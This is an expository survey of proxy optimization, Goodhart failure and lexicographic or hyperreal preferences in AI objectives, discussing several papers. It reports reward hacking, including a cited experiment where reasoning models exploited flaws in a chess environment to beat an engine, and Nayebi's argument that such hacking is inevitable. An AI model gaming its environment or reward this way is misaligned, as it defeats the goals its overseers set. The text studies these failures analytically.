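Limited resources are one reason to expect a harmful kind of dependence. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that changes the state of the world, described by L numerical attributes. A person's true utility depends on all L attributes, but the robot's proxy depends on only some of them. Both functions are continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute they include. Each attribute has a minimum, and a continuous resource constraint becomes strictly tighter as any attribute rises. The robot moves through feasible states and eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

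Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

One example is a recommendation system whose true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of 0 and they start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. If the system maximizes a proxy equal to revenue plus engagement, it ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two. The proxy rises from 6 to 14.1, but true utility falls from 18 to 14.1.

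The second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. For every number u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have true utility of at least u, ignoring the attributes' minimums, must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. The condition holds exactly when, for every proxy, omitted attribute and u, optimizing the proxy eventually drives true utility to u or below if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

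Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises two objections to this condition. The first is that it does not guarantee any loss of true utility when the minimums are fixed. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and x and y must both be at least 0 and satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The condition holds, and optimizing the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. That is lower than the utility of 6 at a starting point of (3, 3), but higher than the utility of 4 at (2, 2).

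The second objection is that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Replacing x + y with the logistic function of x + y leaves the ranking of states unchanged but makes the condition false, even though an agent that maximizes x still ends at the same state. Because the condition depends on which utility values are assigned to the states, and not only on their ranking, it is not much help for preferences that have no utility function.

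Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum be worse than the starting state. If this condition holds and optimization converges, the first theorem implies that the final state is worse than the starting state. The condition uses only the preference order and the theorem does not involve true utility, so the argument also works for a preference that no utility function represents.

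For the lexicographic order, the result depends on which criterion the proxy omits. If x has priority and the proxy is y, every state with x at its minimum is truly worse than any starting state with more x, so Actual Balance holds for every such start. In Neth's example, maximizing y leads from (2, 2) to (0, 4.25), which is worse because x has fallen. If the proxy is x instead, Actual Balance fails, and optimization ends at the true optimum. Under a constraint like the one in Neth's example, maximizing x requires minimizing y, so giving x absolute priority would also mean giving up all of y.

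Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot can avoid harm by holding every omitted attribute constant. Under the lexicographic order, raising y while x stays the same is always an improvement, so this remedy also works without a utility function. Neth doubts that it is practical, because people usually omit attributes they cannot measure, and those are difficult to hold constant. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, but notes that the decline may also be hard to detect and that the damage may be delayed.

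### Whether severe failure is the default

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that severe failure is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimization. It relies on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which compare the tail of the error with the tail of the true goal. According to the paper's summary, optimization stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected value of the true goal falls without limit. The theorems cover particular families of distributions.

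They expect the harmful case because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out, so its tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's. They add that nobody can write down the true goal of such a system mathematically, so nobody can measure the error's tail or find in advance the point where optimization turns harmful. They conclude that developers should limit optimization on principle. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models, told to win against a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment when they judged the engine too strong to beat fairly.

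The main objection to this argument is that heavy-tailed errors don't always lead to bad outcomes. When the tail is heavy, the outcome depends on what the options with extreme errors are like, and the three cases above show that these can be excellent, average or terrible. Not knowing the shape of the tail is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy or that options with extreme errors are bad. The argument is stronger when the proxy omits attributes that compete with it for resources, because optimizing the proxy then tends to make those attributes worse.

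Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without using tails. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to perform above a safety threshold. The minimum is a product of two factors:

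- One factor is 1/p, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. If p is small, a safe proxy must correctly rate many alternative outcomes, since most will turn out to be unattainable.
- The other is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One comes up heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the performance expected from maximizing an arbitrary reward.

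If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if the factors are far larger. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

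The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Real preferences have more structure than this. For example, a regulator who ranks reservoirs first by purity and then by cost can state that rule in one sentence, and it covers every possible reservoir.

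Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy containing no more than that improves on the best uninformed policies if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to them. The proof requires that some of these policies turn out better than others. The result agrees with the worked case, where moderate selection raised the expected x to 0.975 before harder selection lowered it.

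### Rare states

Testing a proxy on random samples may not reveal the options that later cause it to fail. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication and computation people and AI systems need to agree on the expected values of several objectives. In one part of the analysis, agents with limited computing power estimate one another's expectations by sampling. If two agents' initial beliefs differ by as little as ν, they may need at least on the order of 1/ν samples. Nayebi constructs a case in which ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states D, so the agents need exponentially many samples.

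Nayebi concludes from this and a related result that reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because finite samples include too few of the rare states with high losses. The theorem shows only that a hard case exists for this kind of sampling. It does not show that typical problems are hard or that an optimizer will find the states the samples missed. In the design with weight gaps for corrigible agents, Nayebi tries to avoid the difficulty by specifying only a few safety objectives.

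The concern about rare states applies to the weighted sum. In the worked case with ε = 0.001, the second term exceeds 1, the width of x's range, only when y is above 1,000, which is true of one option in a million. A designer who tests 10,000 random options has a 99 per cent chance of seeing none of these. A maximizer that searches 100 million options will find about 100 of them, and its top choice will have an expected x close to 0.5. A smaller weight makes these options even less likely to appear in a test.

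Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, for example by deliberately searching for failures. For x + εy, this means looking for options with extreme values of y and checking how much x they have.

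## Doing without a single scalar: vector utilities, infinitesimals and slack

A weighted sum misranks outcomes because it combines two criteria in one real number. A chooser can avoid these errors by keeping the criteria separate and comparing them in order of priority, or by using a number system larger than the real numbers. Both methods represent an absolute priority exactly. But with either method, a chooser who has to estimate the first criterion can still choose badly.

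### Lists of criteria

By Chipman's theorem, every complete and transitive preference has an exact representation as a list of utility functions in order of priority. These functions can be yes-or-no criteria, one for each outcome z, that test whether an outcome is at least as good as z. By the axiom of choice, we can order the criteria so that any non-empty collection of them has a first member. If a ≻ b, no criterion favours b, because a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as. The criterion for a itself favours a. The first criterion on which a and b differ therefore ranks them correctly.

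Much shorter lists often work. Ten criteria are enough to rank 1,000 outcomes. If we number the outcomes from worst to best in binary, the digits can serve as the criteria, starting from the left, and ten binary digits can express 1,024 numbers. A preference with a utility function u needs only a single infinite sequence of criteria, one for each rational number q, which an outcome meets if its utility is at least q. For the lexicographic order on the plane, one such sequence for x followed by another for y is enough.

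A single sequence of criteria cannot represent the lexicographic plane. If one did, we could score each outcome by adding 3⁻ⁿ for every criterion n it meets. At the first criterion where two outcomes differ, the preferred one would gain 3⁻ⁿ, and all later criteria together could offset at most half of that, so it would have the higher score. The score would then be a utility function for the plane, which has none. Some criteria must therefore come after infinitely many others. A chooser who checks the criteria for x one at a time would never reach y when x is tied, because no finite number of checks can establish an exact tie.

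Preferences over lotteries have similar representations, as Hausner's theorem showed for finitely many outcomes. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) extends this to lotteries with countably many possible outcomes. If such a preference satisfies a generalized independence axiom, a possibly infinite list of bounded real numbers in order of priority represents it, even without continuity.

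### Infinitesimals

A positive infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number has this property. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals, and they obey the same laws of arithmetic.

Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, constructs such an extension using the compactness theorem from logic. The construction starts with all the statements in a basic formal language that are true of the real numbers, then adds a new symbol c and the statement "c is greater than r" for every real number r. Any finite number of these statements can be true together, because some real number is large enough to serve as c. By the compactness theorem, all of them can then be true together in some number system. That system contains every real number and a number c larger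 than all of them. The reciprocal of c, ε = 1/c, is a positive infinitesimal.

With this ε, the score x + εy represents the lexicographic order exactly. The difference between the scores of two outcomes is

(x − x′) + ε(y − y′).

If x > x′, the first term is a positive real number, and the infinitesimal second term is too small to offset it. If x = x′, the sign of y − y′ determines the ranking. The values of y must be finite, because an infinitesimal multiplied by an infinitely large number can be as large as an ordinary real number.

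Another standard construction treats each hyperreal number as an infinite sequence of real numbers, and ranks one above another if its terms are larger from some point on. An additional rule settles the cases in which neither sequence stays larger. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is then an infinitesimal, and the sequence of weighted sums x + y/n is a single exact score. This makes precise the idea of calculating with a small weight and letting it go to zero, but the score is not a real number. Rizza also cites a theorem by Skala that every complete and transitive preference, including the long orders, has a utility function in some extension of the real numbers.

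Hyperreal numbers also restore continuity over lotteries, as Pruss (2024) points out. Suppose catastrophe has utility −1, getting nothing has 0 and getting a dollar has ε. A gamble with probability p of catastrophe and otherwise a dollar is exactly as good as getting nothing if

−p + (1 − p)ε = 0, which means p = ε/(1 + ε).

This probability is infinitesimal, so no gamble with a real-valued probability would work. *When No Price Is Right* (2022) adds that hyperreal utilities can represent every preference based on a list of probability distributions in order of priority, as well as some preferences that no such list can represent.

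The preference does not determine which infinitesimal to use. Rizza notes that there are uncountably many, and ε, 2ε and ε² all give the same ranking of outcomes with real x and y. The choice matters only when probabilities or amounts are infinitesimal. For example, replacing ε with 2ε almost doubles the break-even probability above. A computer can store x + εy as the pair (x, y) and compare x first, so in practice the hyperreal score is the lexicographic comparison in a different notation.

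### Severity levels

Louis Brown applied this approach to ethics in *Torture and Dust Specks and Joy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post responds to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether fifty years of torture for one person would be worse than a speck of dust in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. Brown believes that no number of dust specks is as bad as the torture.

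In Brown's scheme, two harms are at the same severity level if enough repetitions of either would outweigh the other. Each possible world has a vector with one component for each level, and the most severe level at which two worlds differ determines which is better. A world with one case of torture and 100 dust specks has the vector (−1, −100), which ranks below (0, −N), a world with N dust specks and no torture, for every N. The ranking does not depend on the units. Someone whose unit of torture includes one dust speck would write the first world as (−1, −99), which still ranks below (0, −N).

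One objection in the comments uses a list of harms running from fifty years of torture through a broken arm and a broken toe to a dust speck. If the torture is infinitely worse than the speck, then some harm on the list must be infinitely worse than the next, however many intermediate harms one adds. A reply points out that heaps of sand exist even though it is hard to say how many grains make one. But a ranking by severity level needs an exact boundary, and people can use the word "heap" without one.

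Other commenters argue that only the top level of the scheme matters in practice, because almost any action slightly changes the probability of the worst outcomes. One might as well use the top level as an ordinary utility function. Brown counters with the choice between granola and cereal, where nobody can detect which is more likely to lead to the destruction of the universe. A commenter replies that the granola manufacturer's owner might have interests in the oil industry, and that even this slight connection to climate change should then decide the choice. Brown answers that time spent on such questions would do more good on other decisions. Brown adds that the lower levels are still needed to compare worlds, because a world without dust specks is better than an otherwise identical world with them.

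The commenters are right about a chooser that acts on every difference in its estimates, however small. Brown's answer works if the chooser treats differences as ties when they are too small to detect. But the first criterion then no longer has absolute priority, because the chooser may give up a stated amount of it, called slack, to improve the second.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate train agents on several rewards without asking the designer to choose weights. In one family of algorithms, the agent estimates, for each reward, the future return from taking each action in each state. It then chooses an action as follows:

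1. Keep every action whose estimated return on the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the highest.
2. Among those, keep every action whose estimated return on the second reward is within τ of the highest, and continue in this way through the remaining rewards.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random.

The agent also tries random actions, but less often as training goes on. In one version, it estimates a lower-priority reward by assuming that its later actions will also pass the tests for the higher-priority rewards.

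These algorithms provably converge to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite environment, given standard learning conditions and a small enough τ. The proof requires τ to be positive but less than the difference in true return between any two actions in the same state, on any reward. Read literally, this excludes exact ties, and without ties the second reward would never matter, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest non-zero difference. As with the gap in the g/R condition, a designer usually cannot know this difference in advance. For larger τ, the first return provably ends up at most τ/(1 − γ) below its optimum. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1.

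Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first return and then, more slowly, the second, while requiring the first to stay within a shrinking tolerance of the level it has reached. Each training step follows a weighted sum of the objectives, and the algorithm increases the weight on the first whenever its return falls too low. The method therefore still uses a scalar at each step, with weights that adapt to the environment.

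The researchers compared three of their algorithms with three existing methods for learning under constraints, running each algorithm ten times in each environment. Their algorithms had to minimize a safety cost first and then maximize reward.

- In CartSafe, the agent gets more reward for keeping a pole higher on a moving cart and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. All three lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. The one based on estimated returns earned the most reward of any safe method, roughly matching algorithms that ignored the cost. The two that adjusted the policy directly reduced the cost further but earned less.
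- In GridNav, the agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares, and a random move replaces its own 10 per cent of the time. The algorithm based on estimated returns was the safest of all but earned no reward. The other two earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the existing methods.
- In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often.

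The researchers call the last result a graceful failure, because the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. Someone who gave safety absolute priority might disagree, since the agents' failure to learn safer driving does not show that it was impossible. In a separate test on random environments with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

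### Thresholds in sequential choice

A threshold is a fixed level of the first criterion beyond which further improvement does not count, whereas slack is an allowed shortfall from the best available level. A passenger who wants to arrive within 30 minutes sets a threshold, and one who accepts a journey up to 20 per cent longer than the fastest allows some slack. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) find that algorithms that learn with thresholds often perform badly.

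These algorithms adapt Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the best continuation. This works for a single reward because the best continuation depends only on the current state. With thresholds, the best continuation can also depend on past rewards. An agent that has already earned enough of the first reward should turn to the second, while another in the same state may still need more of the first.

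Tercan and Prabhu also found failures in a common type of task, in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. The agent may never reach the goal. For example, suppose reaching the goal earns the same reward however long it takes, and the second objective is to avoid rough ground. If the goal lies beyond rough ground, waiting on smooth ground scores the same on the first objective as moving forward, because the agent could still reach the goal later. Waiting scores better on the second objective, so the agent waits, and it may make the same choice at every step.

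According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and others had earlier found that the thresholded method did much better than weighted sums on frontiers that bow inward. It did worse when the agent received rewards along the way, because it did not take past rewards into account.

Slack also causes problems in sequential choice. Tercan and Prabhu report that an earlier slack-based algorithm is guaranteed to find the desired policy only if the slack is small, usually too small to express what users want. They propose adjusting the policy directly to improve the most important objective still below its threshold, while limiting the direction of each change to protect the objectives ranked above it.

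### Learning the criteria from preferences

In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar introduce LORI, a method that learns several reward functions and their order of priority from comparisons between pairs of options. Each reward has a threshold for what counts as a significant difference. If two options do not differ significantly on the first reward, the second reward decides. The model treats these judgements as random to allow for inconsistent choices. It looks for the rewards and thresholds that make the observed choices most likely.

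The researchers tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The true objective was first to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above 5, and then to make the tumour as small as possible. From 1,000 comparisons, LORI learned to predict new preferences with 92.4 per cent accuracy. A method that learned a single reward from comparisons reached 89.1 per cent, and one that learned a single reward from the simulated clinicians' behaviour reached 88.1 per cent. Under the simulated preferences, the policy trained with LORI's rewards beat the clinicians' policy 71.5 per cent of the time. The policies trained with either single reward did so about 66 per cent of the time, and the optimal policy did so 75.1 per cent of the time.

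This test suited LORI, because the simulation generated preferences with the same kind of model that LORI fits. The first reward also stops rising when the average blood count reaches 5, so many treatments tie on it and the second reward often matters. When a single reward generated the preferences, LORI still did best, but by a smaller margin.

They also applied LORI to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by liver allocations in the United States. They described each possible match by the patient's need for a transplant and the expected benefit, both measured in days of survival. The single-reward method gave a constant exchange rate between the two. In LORI's estimate, need came first, and no difference in benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days. This fits American practice, in which the sickest patients receive offers first and clinicians may then decline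 an organ to wait for a more beneficial one.

However, the priority that LORI found is not quite absolute. Its first reward weights each day of need at 0.0139 and each day of benefit at 0.0001. Taken at face value, these weights mean that 139 days of benefit offset one day of need, so a large enough difference in benefit could still outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

### When exact comparison follows noise

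Exact comparison removes the errors that come from the trade-off weight, but not errors in measuring the criteria. Suppose 1,000 options have the same true x, and y is uniform between 0 and 1. The true order would pick the option with the highest y, which averages 0.999. Now suppose the chooser sees each x with a small, independent, normally distributed error. The estimates almost never tie, so an exact lexicographic chooser picks the option with the largest positive error. That option's expected y is 0.5, however small the errors and however many the options. Hyperreal utilities and u = x both lead to the same choice.

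A weighted sum does much better if its weight is large compared with the noise. A chooser with slack also does much better, by keeping every option whose estimated x is within a set amount of the highest estimate and then picking the one with the most y. The table gives the approximate expected y when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.0001.

| Method | Weight or slack of 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
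|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Slack | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The example favours these methods because the options are always tied on true x. When the options differ in true x, these methods may give up some of it. By the guarantee at the start of the previous section, an exact lexicographic chooser whose estimates are all within δ of the truth loses at most 2δ of x. A chooser with slack s can lose up to 2δ + s, and so can a weighted sum with weight s if y ranges from 0 to 1. A slack a few times larger than the errors adds only a moderate amount to the possible loss and lets the second criterion affect the choice again.

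Exact priority can be worse when x is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, because the chooser gives up any amount of y for a tiny increase in x, even if that increase comes entirely from the proxy's errors.

### Slack and cycles

Slack limits the loss in x even if y is unbounded. On the earlier straight frontier with K = 2,000, the weighted sum with ε = 0.001 gave up all of x, while a slack of 0.001 leads to x = 0.999 and y = 2.

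This limit depends on measuring slack from the best x on the whole menu. Comparing options two at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose a regulator allows a slack of 0.03 percentage points of purity and considers three new reservoirs:

- P has a purity of 99.90 per cent and saves 2 million dollars.
- Q has a purity of 99.88 per cent and saves 10 million dollars.
- R has a purity of 99.86 per cent and saves 20 million dollars.

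Q beats P, because their purities differ by only 0.02 and Q saves more. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because their purities differ by 0.04, which is more than the slack. No utility function, priority list or hyperreal score can represent this cycle. A regulator who always compares a new reservoir with the current one could lose 0.02 points of purity at each step, with no limit on the total loss.

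The LORI paper gives a similar cycle with the options (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) and a slack of 1. It says each option beats the next with a probability above one half, even when choices are partly random. But when the consistency parameter is 1, the value the paper specifies, the model's formula gives only 0.48 for two of the three comparisons. All three probabilities exceed one half if the parameter is 2.

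Measuring slack from the best option on the menu avoids cycles within a single choice, but choices from different menus may be inconsistent. The regulator picks R when only Q and R are available. Adding P raises the highest purity to 99.90, which rules out R, so the regulator picks Q. No fixed ranking without ties produces both choices.

A fixed threshold or a fixed grid keeps the preference transitive. With a threshold, the regulator treats all reservoirs above a certain purity as equally pure, but to set it at a useful level, the regulator must know what purity is attainable. With a grid, a tiny difference in purity can still decide between two reservoirs if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

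### Separate rewards or a well-chosen scalar

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that advanced AI systems need several rewards, not a single scalar one, to act as people want. Separate rewards avoid the problems with weights described earlier and make mistakes easier to see. If an agent's total score rises from 10 to 12, a designer cannot tell whether safety improved or fell, but could tell from separate scores for safety and usefulness. The designer could also change the priorities later without measuring everything again.

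Keeping two rewards separate has these advantages even if neither reward has absolute priority. A strict lexicographic rule is one way to resolve conflicts between them, but it always favours the first reward, even when the conflict exists only because of noise. Slack and thresholds are other ways, but the designer has to choose their size, just as they would have to choose a weight.

A scalar has practical advantages when the designer can choose it well. Its choices are transitive, and as Tercan and Prabhu note, a weighted sum of rewards works with standard learning algorithms. They consider it a reasonable choice when the objectives have comparable units, such as money. A bounded weighted sum also limits the loss in x, and small errors in x need not prevent the second criterion from affecting the choice. Its main weakness is that someone has to decide how much x is worth giving up. But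 an exact priority would misrepresent the preferences of a person who would accept a small enough loss of purity to save a large amount of money.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by measuring the rewards separately and using a bounded weighted sum to choose. If the chosen options start to gain y while losing x, the designer can see this in the separate measurements, provided they are accurate enough.
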